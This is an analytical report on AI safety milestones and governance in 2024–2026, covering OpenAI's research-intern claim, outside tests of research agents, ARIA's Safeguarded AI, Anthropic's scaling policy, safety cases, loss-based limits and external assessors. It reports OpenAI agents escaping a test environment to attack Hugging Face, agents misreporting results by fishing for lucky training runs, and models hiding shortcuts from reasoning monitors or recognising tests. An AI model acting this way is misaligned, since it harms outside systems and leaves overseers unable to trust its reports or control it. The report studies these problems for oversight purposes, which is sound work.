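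Christiano gives any one approach at most even odds of working, though several together might do better if they don't all fail for the same reason. These odds are an informed judgement, not a measurement, and his estimates of the danger have changed quickly. In September, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three, and warned that such numbers were not precise or stable (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). By November he was telling Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

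## Dated targets: OpenAI's research intern and Britain's Safeguarded AI, 2024–2026

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set new dates for an automated researcher. They aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. In 2023 OpenAI had planned to use an automated researcher to align superintelligence. The new dates were only for building the researcher, so OpenAI could meet both without solving alignment.

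Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had started a programme in 2024, Safeguarded AI, meant to show that AI systems could come with numerical guarantees of safety. By the end of 2026, OpenAI had announced that it had met its first target, while ARIA had dropped much of its original plan.

### What counted as an intern

The day after the livestream, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to have systems that could do AI research at an intern's level. According to The Decoder, the intern was meant to speed up human researchers significantly, and the 2028 system would run research projects on its own. Altman was cautious about both, calling the intern "plausible" in the livestream. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes him saying afterwards, "We may totally fail at this goal".

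These accounts distinguish an assistant from an independent researcher, but they leave out which tasks the intern had to manage, how often it had to succeed and who would decide whether it had met the target. Comparisons with human interns don't clarify this much, because one intern might be a doctoral student who finishes a publishable paper over the summer and another an undergraduate who cleans up data.

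OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, that it had reached its research intern goal "according to our measurements". The same document defined a research intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days.

That is a fair reading of the word "intern". But OpenAI chose the target, defined it after learning what its models could do, and graded itself, whereas DARPA has government teams test the quantum computing companies it funds. Because OpenAI had not set a pass mark in October 2025, someone who doubted the claim in September 2026 could not check it against one.

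### Agent hours and research results

Most of the figures OpenAI published in September measure how much its staff use AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest users were using more than $7,000 worth. Until June, the agents combined ran for fewer hours than people worked, but by mid-August they were running for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday.

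A workday here is eight hours, so one agent running around the clock logs three workdays a day. The 3.1 figure is therefore about what OpenAI would get if each researcher kept one agent running all the time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people work, but the figure counts the hours agents run, whether or not they solve the problem.

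Other figures come closer to measuring results. Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025, although the company also had far more computing power by then. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. This suggests agents were solving problems that used to take colleagues' time.

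The most relevant evidence is how often agents finished the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose for both shorter and longer tasks. OpenAI charts these rates without giving percentages in the text. It does say that over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

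The phrase "under human direction" allows for help, so this finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim. But the definition also mentions tasks that take a few days, and the text gives no success or intervention rate for those. The analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well have been the ones most like real research.

OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up by as much as these figures. If writing code and running experiments take up 60% of a project and agents make both ten times as fast, the project finishes only about 2.2 times as fast, because the other 40% takes as long as before (1 / (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2). High-level planning, which is part of that 40%, still made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

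In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot on one task with an obvious score. Because it compared two models with each other, it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. It does measure progress on the task itself, which hours and spending cannot, and OpenAI could run the same kind of trial on its own staff.

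### Why a better researcher might not be a safer one

Research ability is how well a system can pursue a goal, and alignment is about which goal it pursues, so a system can have the first without the second. This happened at OpenAI in the weeks before it announced the intern, when a group of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack took considerable technical skill, and the definition of an intern does not address such behaviour, so the same agents could still have qualified.

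OpenAI thinks automating AI research can help with safety because "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". It also expects such systems to help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. In an essay published the same day, which Kahn quotes, Pachocki wrote that the need to build such defences was the strongest argument he saw for training much smarter models quickly.

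Kahn calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. That seems a little harsh, since a careful developer may need strong models to defend against dangerous systems if others are going to build them anyway. But this argument only works if the defences arrive before the dangers, and Pachocki was not confident that they would. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI also says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace.

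OpenAI could at least report how much its agents contribute to alignment. Its September figures sort the agents' work by phase, such as designing, building and analysing, rather than by purpose, so readers can't tell how much of it went into making models safer. This matters because, as Carlsmith acknowledged, alignment research may be harder to automate than other research.

### Two outside tests of original research

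An intern works on tasks that someone else has defined. To meet the 2028 target, a system will have to choose its own approach and recognise when that approach isn't working. In 2026, two outside groups tested whether AI systems could do this. The research group Epoch AI reported its results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), and a team led from Princeton University reported its results in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

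| | Owen and Bye | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Invent a training method that beats a strong existing one | Answer the research question of an unpublished paper |
| Main models | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Resources | 3,000 hours of chip time each, no internet | Six days, $3,000 of model use, chip time and the internet |
| Judge | A test score, compared with a human method's | The authors of the original paper |
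| Result | 15% of the human method's gain for Sol, none for Fable 5 | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections |

The human method in Epoch's test came from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper too recent for either model to have seen. In the usual training, a model that writes a faulty program gets a single score, which doesn't show where the mistake was. The new method also uses the error message, so the model can learn from its mistakes in more detail. The agents' score works like the PGR of Anthropic's automated researchers, with the human method as the ceiling.

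On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain over the existing method, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after the same training time, the share fell to 15%. If the existing method scored 50% and the human method 60%, a 15% share would mean a score of 51.5%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned.

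Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out entirely. An agent like this is less useful even when it succeeds, because a person has to check everything it reports.

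Newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 failed to match the result even when the testers gave it the paper, so the agents had trouble both coming up with a good idea and carrying it out.

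Epoch's comparison is demanding, however, because a published method is one of the ideas that worked. Many human teams with the same chips and starting point would probably have found nothing either. The test also covers only one invention.

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent two less clear-cut research questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. People who had spent months on each question then graded the agent's paper on it as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

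The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken chip servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the test, the team surveyed 12 of its members, and nearly all who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' first ideas also resembled those of the original authors.

The agents lacked judgement. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents rejected their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, then presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed, which a grader called "a huge leap". Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

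The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders found most serious. The agents added caveats in response but kept the same approach. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The reviews therefore don't establish that AI is better at judging research than at doing it, though that is possible and would be good news for scalable oversight.

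Two papers are a small sample. The graders co-wrote the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own answers to the questions. Still, both papers broke the conference's rules, and another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Unlike the agents in Epoch's test, these agents did not significantly misrepresent their results. They tended to drop attractive claims that their experiments didn't support.

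Neither study refutes OpenAI's claim about the intern, since agents that can do all the engineering for a paper fit the September definition quite well. They do suggest that, as of mid-2026, a lot of work remained to reach the 2028 target. Models have improved since, and Owen and Bye call the progress exceptionally fast. But in November Epoch tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

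### ARIA's plan for a guarantee

ARIA gave Safeguarded AI £59 million. The first programme director, David Dalrymple, started from a weakness in ordinary safety tests, which put a sample of questions to a model and count the unsafe answers. If 30,000 random trials produce no unsafe answers, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. But this estimate holds only for situations like those in the sample, and users will come up with others.

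Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, wanted a limit that holds for every situation in a defined set:

for every C in I, P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p

Here, I is an infinite set of conditions the AI system might plausibly encounter, C is any one of them, and p is the highest risk people have agreed to accept. In one of his examples, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the system harms someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing.

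AI would do most of the work of proving this. First, AI helps experts write a mathematical model of the setting, such as an electricity grid, and a precise definition of harm, and people audit both. Next, developers train an AI controller for the grid in a form that is easy to analyse. Another AI then searches for a proof that the controller stays within the limit, and a simple, verified program checks the proof. The checker would reject a faulty proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

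People still have to trust the mathematical model of the grid. Parnas had raised the same problem about proofs involving missile-defence software. Dalrymple's answer was to start with problems scientists already understood and could predict, such as balancing a grid or managing a supply chain, where no enemy shapes part of the situation.

He divided the programme into three areas, each meant to disprove a common objection.

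| Area | Objection | Planned demonstration | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can define real-world safety mathematically | Software that lets experts write and check such definitions | ARIA expanded it |
| Machine learning | AI that meets such a definition can't compete | A controller, tested in simulation, with a proven risk limit and better results than uncertified ones | ARIA cancelled its main phase in November 2025 |
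| Applications | Nobody would use it | An organisation that keeps such a system in real use | ARIA moved the focus to cybersecurity in 2026 |

The final aim was to demonstrate AI that outperformed existing operations, and was more robust, in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. The applications teams were to set the tests for the machine-learning team, so that it would not have judged its own work. These were good milestones because each addressed a specific doubt, and an outsider could have checked whether the controller had a proof and whether it did better than the alternatives.

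Success would have provided evidence about narrow systems in well-understood settings, but much less about a general assistant. Dalrymple hoped to get around this limitation by persuading the world to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems until it was safe to do more. He estimated from rough modelling that rival countries and companies might agree if the wait was under 15 years and they got more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

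### How the plan changed

In June 2025 ARIA invited teams to compete for £18 million to run the machine-learning area. It stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary models would soon have many of the capabilities the winning team was supposed to build, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. When he mentioned this to a colleague, the colleague suggested stopping the competition immediately.

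ARIA then cancelled its planned call for applications in areas such as grids and supply chains, but let existing projects finish. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. In May 2026 Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* set out a new plan that moved the £18 million into tools. Her second reason for the change was that timely international agreement to use powerful AI only behind such safeguards had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient.

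Safeguarded AI's first focus is software security. About a decade ago, a DARPA programme produced software with mathematical proofs of correctness, and the software withstood experts' attempts to break into the systems that used it, including a crewed helicopter. Writing such proofs was very slow, but AI may make it much faster. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects with a total of £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

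Stopping the competition was probably sensible. It freed £18 million for work that ordinary models were less likely to make redundant. ARIA explained its reasons and kept the old plan online beside the new one, so readers can see exactly what it dropped, which was often impossible with ARPA-E's records of changed milestones. But the programme may now never test its most interesting claim, that an AI controller with a proven risk limit can beat one without. Better general models won't show whether that claim is true, although they may make the experiment cheaper.

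The new goal is also further from alignment. A proof that a firewall meets its specification protects against attackers, including AI ones, but it doesn't align an AI system with what people intend. Ammann lists as open questions whether alignment methods will keep working as models advance and whether leading models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". Her plan depends partly on the answers, because AI agents are supposed to write the proofs.

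It will be harder to tell whether the revised programme has succeeded. Users can compare the verified software with what they have now, and Ammann expects credible demonstrations before the programme ends in late 2027. But she expects the most important applications to come later, from other people using ARIA's tools, and has set no numerical target for them. As of May she had not decided whether to hold another funding round for applications in 2027.

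## Safety conditions for building the next model, 2023–2026

OpenAI could have missed its target for an AI research intern and carried on building models as before. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy meant to be harder to ignore. If a model could seriously help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic must have strong filters against misuse before it releases the model. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. These rules are called if-then commitments. Like a rocket engine test, they set conditions that must be met before work can proceed. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute that studies how to govern AI.

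Most of the conditions concern a model's capabilities, which are easier to test than its goals. Once models could automate much of AI research, the policy also required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

### How Anthropic's conditions changed

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason in writing before it answers.

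The policy had also called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would give a warning well before training reached a dangerous scale. Anthropic's tests in one area were not designed to establish such a buffer, and the company admitted that it could not predict one with confidence. Nobody knew how to measure whether this requirement had been met.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Six months allowed between rounds of tests, up from three | Looser |
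| March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help a government's weapons programme | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Published goals and risk reports become the core of the policy | Replaced |
| Early April 2026 | Threshold for AI research defined as doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Clarified, in the more permissive sense |
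| Late April 2026 | The trust that elects most of the board can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |

Eight days after the May 2025 change to its security standard took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger protections on for the first time. It had not shown that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could not rule this out. The safety condition therefore affected how the company released the model. Anthropic called the change minor, but the change made the condition easier to meet just before it applied.

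By early 2026 Anthropic had trouble telling whether the condition for automated AI research applied. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore took the sensible precaution of publishing a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, much as if the threshold had been crossed.

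Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Some of the later conditions had looked impossible for one company to meet. The research institute RAND, for example, had concluded that nobody could yet reliably protect model weights from the most capable governments. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry. It no longer requires Anthropic to stop alone, although an April update clarified that the company can still pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

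The company now sets out its own goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publicly grades its progress on them. In April it reported that it had met two of them by launching a set of "moonshot" research projects and finishing an internal report on how changing the way it keeps data could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. This was an improvement, because a company can launch a project or finish a report without making any model safer.

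GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A company that misses a published goal may be embarrassed, but it can still build the next model, so the goals are weaker than the mandatory conditions they replaced.

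### A safety case in outline

After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require every offshore operator to write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that its particular installation is safe enough. An AI developer could make such a case before it lets a new model work on the company's own code. The case below is a simplified example for the claim that six months of this work will not lead to a catastrophe.

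| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model could do great harm only by copying its weights or tampering with its successor's training | A review of everything it has permission to do | A route that nobody thought of |
| It will rarely try | Its behaviour in tests and audits | It recognises tests |
| Monitors will catch nearly every attempt | Trials in which testers tell a copy of the model to try | It tries harder, or differently, when nobody has told it to |
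| People can stop an attempt in time | Unannounced drills | The real attempt takes only minutes |

Writing the argument out shows how much depends on each step. Suppose the model handles ten million tasks, attempts something harmful in 1 of every 10,000, and the monitors catch 98% of attempts. It would make 1,000 attempts, and 20 would go undetected. If it actually attempted harm in 1 of every 100 tasks, 2,000 attempts would go undetected, even though the monitors still caught 98%. Evidence for different steps can also share a flaw, as in the example of the five safety tests.

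Despite these difficulties, a safety case is more useful than a list of passed tests, because the developer has to explain why a test result supports the claim and a reviewer can challenge a particular step. But the reviewer still has to judge, without a formula, whether 20 missed attempts are acceptable.

### When good behaviour is weak evidence

The second step in that argument relies on the model's behaviour in tests, which can mislead. For example, a developer might monitor the reasoning a model writes out as it works and, in training, penalise any mention of a shortcut, such as code that recognises a test and prints the expected answer. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or just by no longer mentioning them.

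Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts before this training and mentioned 90 of them in its written reasoning, and afterwards it takes 60 on the same tasks and mentions 30. It would easily pass a test that required halving the number mentioned. But the number of unmentioned shortcuts has risen from 10 to 30, so someone who relies on the written reasoning now misses half of the shortcuts instead of a tenth. A developer that wants to use the reasoning as evidence therefore has a good reason not to train against it.

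The model may also suspect that it is being tested. For example, its written reasoning might mention in 900 of 1,000 trials that it could be in an alignment evaluation.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving any better because of it. If it suspects a test just as often during ordinary work, its suspicion can't help it tell the two apart. To interpret the 900, a tester would need the same figure for real use. The tester would also need to know how the model behaves when it is less suspicious, which Leike's colleagues checked for Opus 4.5.

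A clean result is weaker evidence if the model often suspects it is being tested. If the model behaves well in all 1,000 trials, the tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of such cases. If the tester counts only the 100 trials in which the model did not raise the possibility of a test, the limit rises to about 3%. Even those 100 may include some where the model suspected a test but did not write it down.

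### Limits on how capable models may become

Developers could respond by holding back capabilities until they have better evidence of alignment. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI argued for something like this in September 2026 in his essay *An Alien Mind*, quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026). He expected the current speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive the development of their successors. He wrote that OpenAI would withhold further scaling by itself if necessary, but that "broader interventions are required". Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, summarised these as including international coordination to enforce commitments to formal safety bars.

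A shared bar needs a shared measure. In November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one based on how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. Perplexity measures how surprised the model is by text it has not seen before. If the model gives the N correct tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

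perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives every correct next token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely options. A model that gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32 also has a perplexity of 8, because the formula uses a geometric average. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower is better for both measures.

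Pachocki regards the rest of AI development mostly as ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. To predict the next line of a program or a proof, a model has to learn something about programming or mathematics. But prediction scores are only loosely linked to ability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, does not always favour the more accurate model. For example, a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 40% and a wrong one 60% never ranks the correct token first, but its perplexity is 2.5. A model that gives the correct token 90% nine times out of ten and 0.001% the tenth time is right 90% of the time, but its perplexity is about 3.5.

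Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, before they train the model to behave in a particular way, so the score contains no information about alignment. They could train one copy of the model to be an honest assistant and another to be a deceptive one, and both would have started from the same score. A perplexity limit can therefore set the point at which developers must stop and check a model, but they need another test to determine whether it passes.

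Under the proposal described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), developers would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Choosing that milestone is the harder part, and it raises the problems with test evidence described above.

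On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Their broader reason was that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. This treats alignment and control as separate conditions, so a good alignment result alone would not be enough to allow building the next model.

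OpenAI also published its own loss scores for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of held-out data from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The published scores gave outsiders a useful warning of this acceleration that they would not otherwise have had. But the amount of held-out data was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

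Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Fermi knew what would happen when k passed 1, but nobody can predict what a model will be able to do when its loss falls by another 0.1. Any limit would therefore have to be a guess that people revise as they learn more.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and explaining why he would not base a limit on loss alone. His first objection was that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, through rewards, to reason, write code and act as assistants. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The figures come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal,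 2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

An agreement not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss suggests the least it can do but not the most.

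He also thinks the measure is easy to game. As *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026, in Chinese) explains, developers could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, and so stay within the limit while giving up almost nothing. Under Goodhart's law, scores usually end up looking too good, but here developers would have an incentive to make their models look less capable.

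A limit on pretraining could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trains models with rewards in thousands of environments, and that it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit meant to give companies more time to work on alignment could make that work harder.

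Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* suggests how much the first objection matters. Among reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights and the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as at the leading edge (95% range 35% to 75%). A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at best. That would still be a large slowdown, but Ivanov is not sure the result applies to the leading companies. Those companies might also put far more effort into reinforcement learning if it were the only way left to improve their models.

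Kaplan would keep tracking loss but add three measures: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Only the second comes close to measuring alignment, and it tests whether a model could evade monitoring rather than whether it would try to. The combined measures would be harder to game than loss alone, but they would require more judgement about what to do when they conflict.

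### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks companies should slow AI development at particular points, enough to proceed safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the AI first. He announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment first, and no incident had prompted the delay.

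Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reported that Anthropic would postpone the training further if needed. That makes the delay more like a safety condition, since a fixed wait can end with the work unfinished. To check that condition, outsiders would still have to know what standard the work must meet. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use its chips for their later training anyway.

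Amodei's second step was a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. This gives people some time to study the model before using it to develop its successor. He proposed a law requiring a period of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. He also wants governments to be able to block the training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

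*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. It estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect because it would apply to every new AI model. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

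These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and they measure only how much later the capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work could still be valuable if it prevented a theft. But the estimates show that the length of a pause is a poor measure of how much it delays those capabilities. The mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities. Even if each wait delayed everything by its full length, six would add only 84 days.

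Lifland disagrees with Amodei about what kind of limit to set and how long it should last. Given the state of risk assessment, he expects any decision to block a particular model to be a contested judgement. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, and he favours pausing that research while governments negotiate. A cap on computing power is easier to verify than a safety case, but it does not measure whether a model is aligned. It can give alignment researchers more time, but people would still need another way to decide when to lift it.

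### Who grades the result

All of these proposals depend on measurements that companies make internally. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

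The following month OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They work within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. Some limit of this kind is reasonable, because a report on a security weakness could help a thief. But with a delay of a few months, a report could appear after the decision it was meant to inform.

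The agreed scope may matter even more, because an assessor can publish everything it finds and still miss a problem it had no permission to look for. These arrangements are still a clear improvement on September, when OpenAI defined and graded its own research intern. But METR has no power to stop the next model if it reports that a safeguard is inadequate, whereas DARPA can withhold its money from a quantum computing company that fails its tests.

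Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists what outsiders might track: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee a company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Data on the last would have settled the argument over OpenAI's 20% computing pledge to its Superalignment team. Anthropic has published a first set of figures itself and plans to have embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor them.

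When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he wrote that the world should judge all AI developers, including OpenAI, "by externally verifiable behavior and results". He added that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. Anthropic's training delay is an early chance to judge a developer by that standard. The METR staff inside Anthropic may be able to see when pretraining starts and what security and alignment work came first, and Anthropic has agreed not to veto what they publish.
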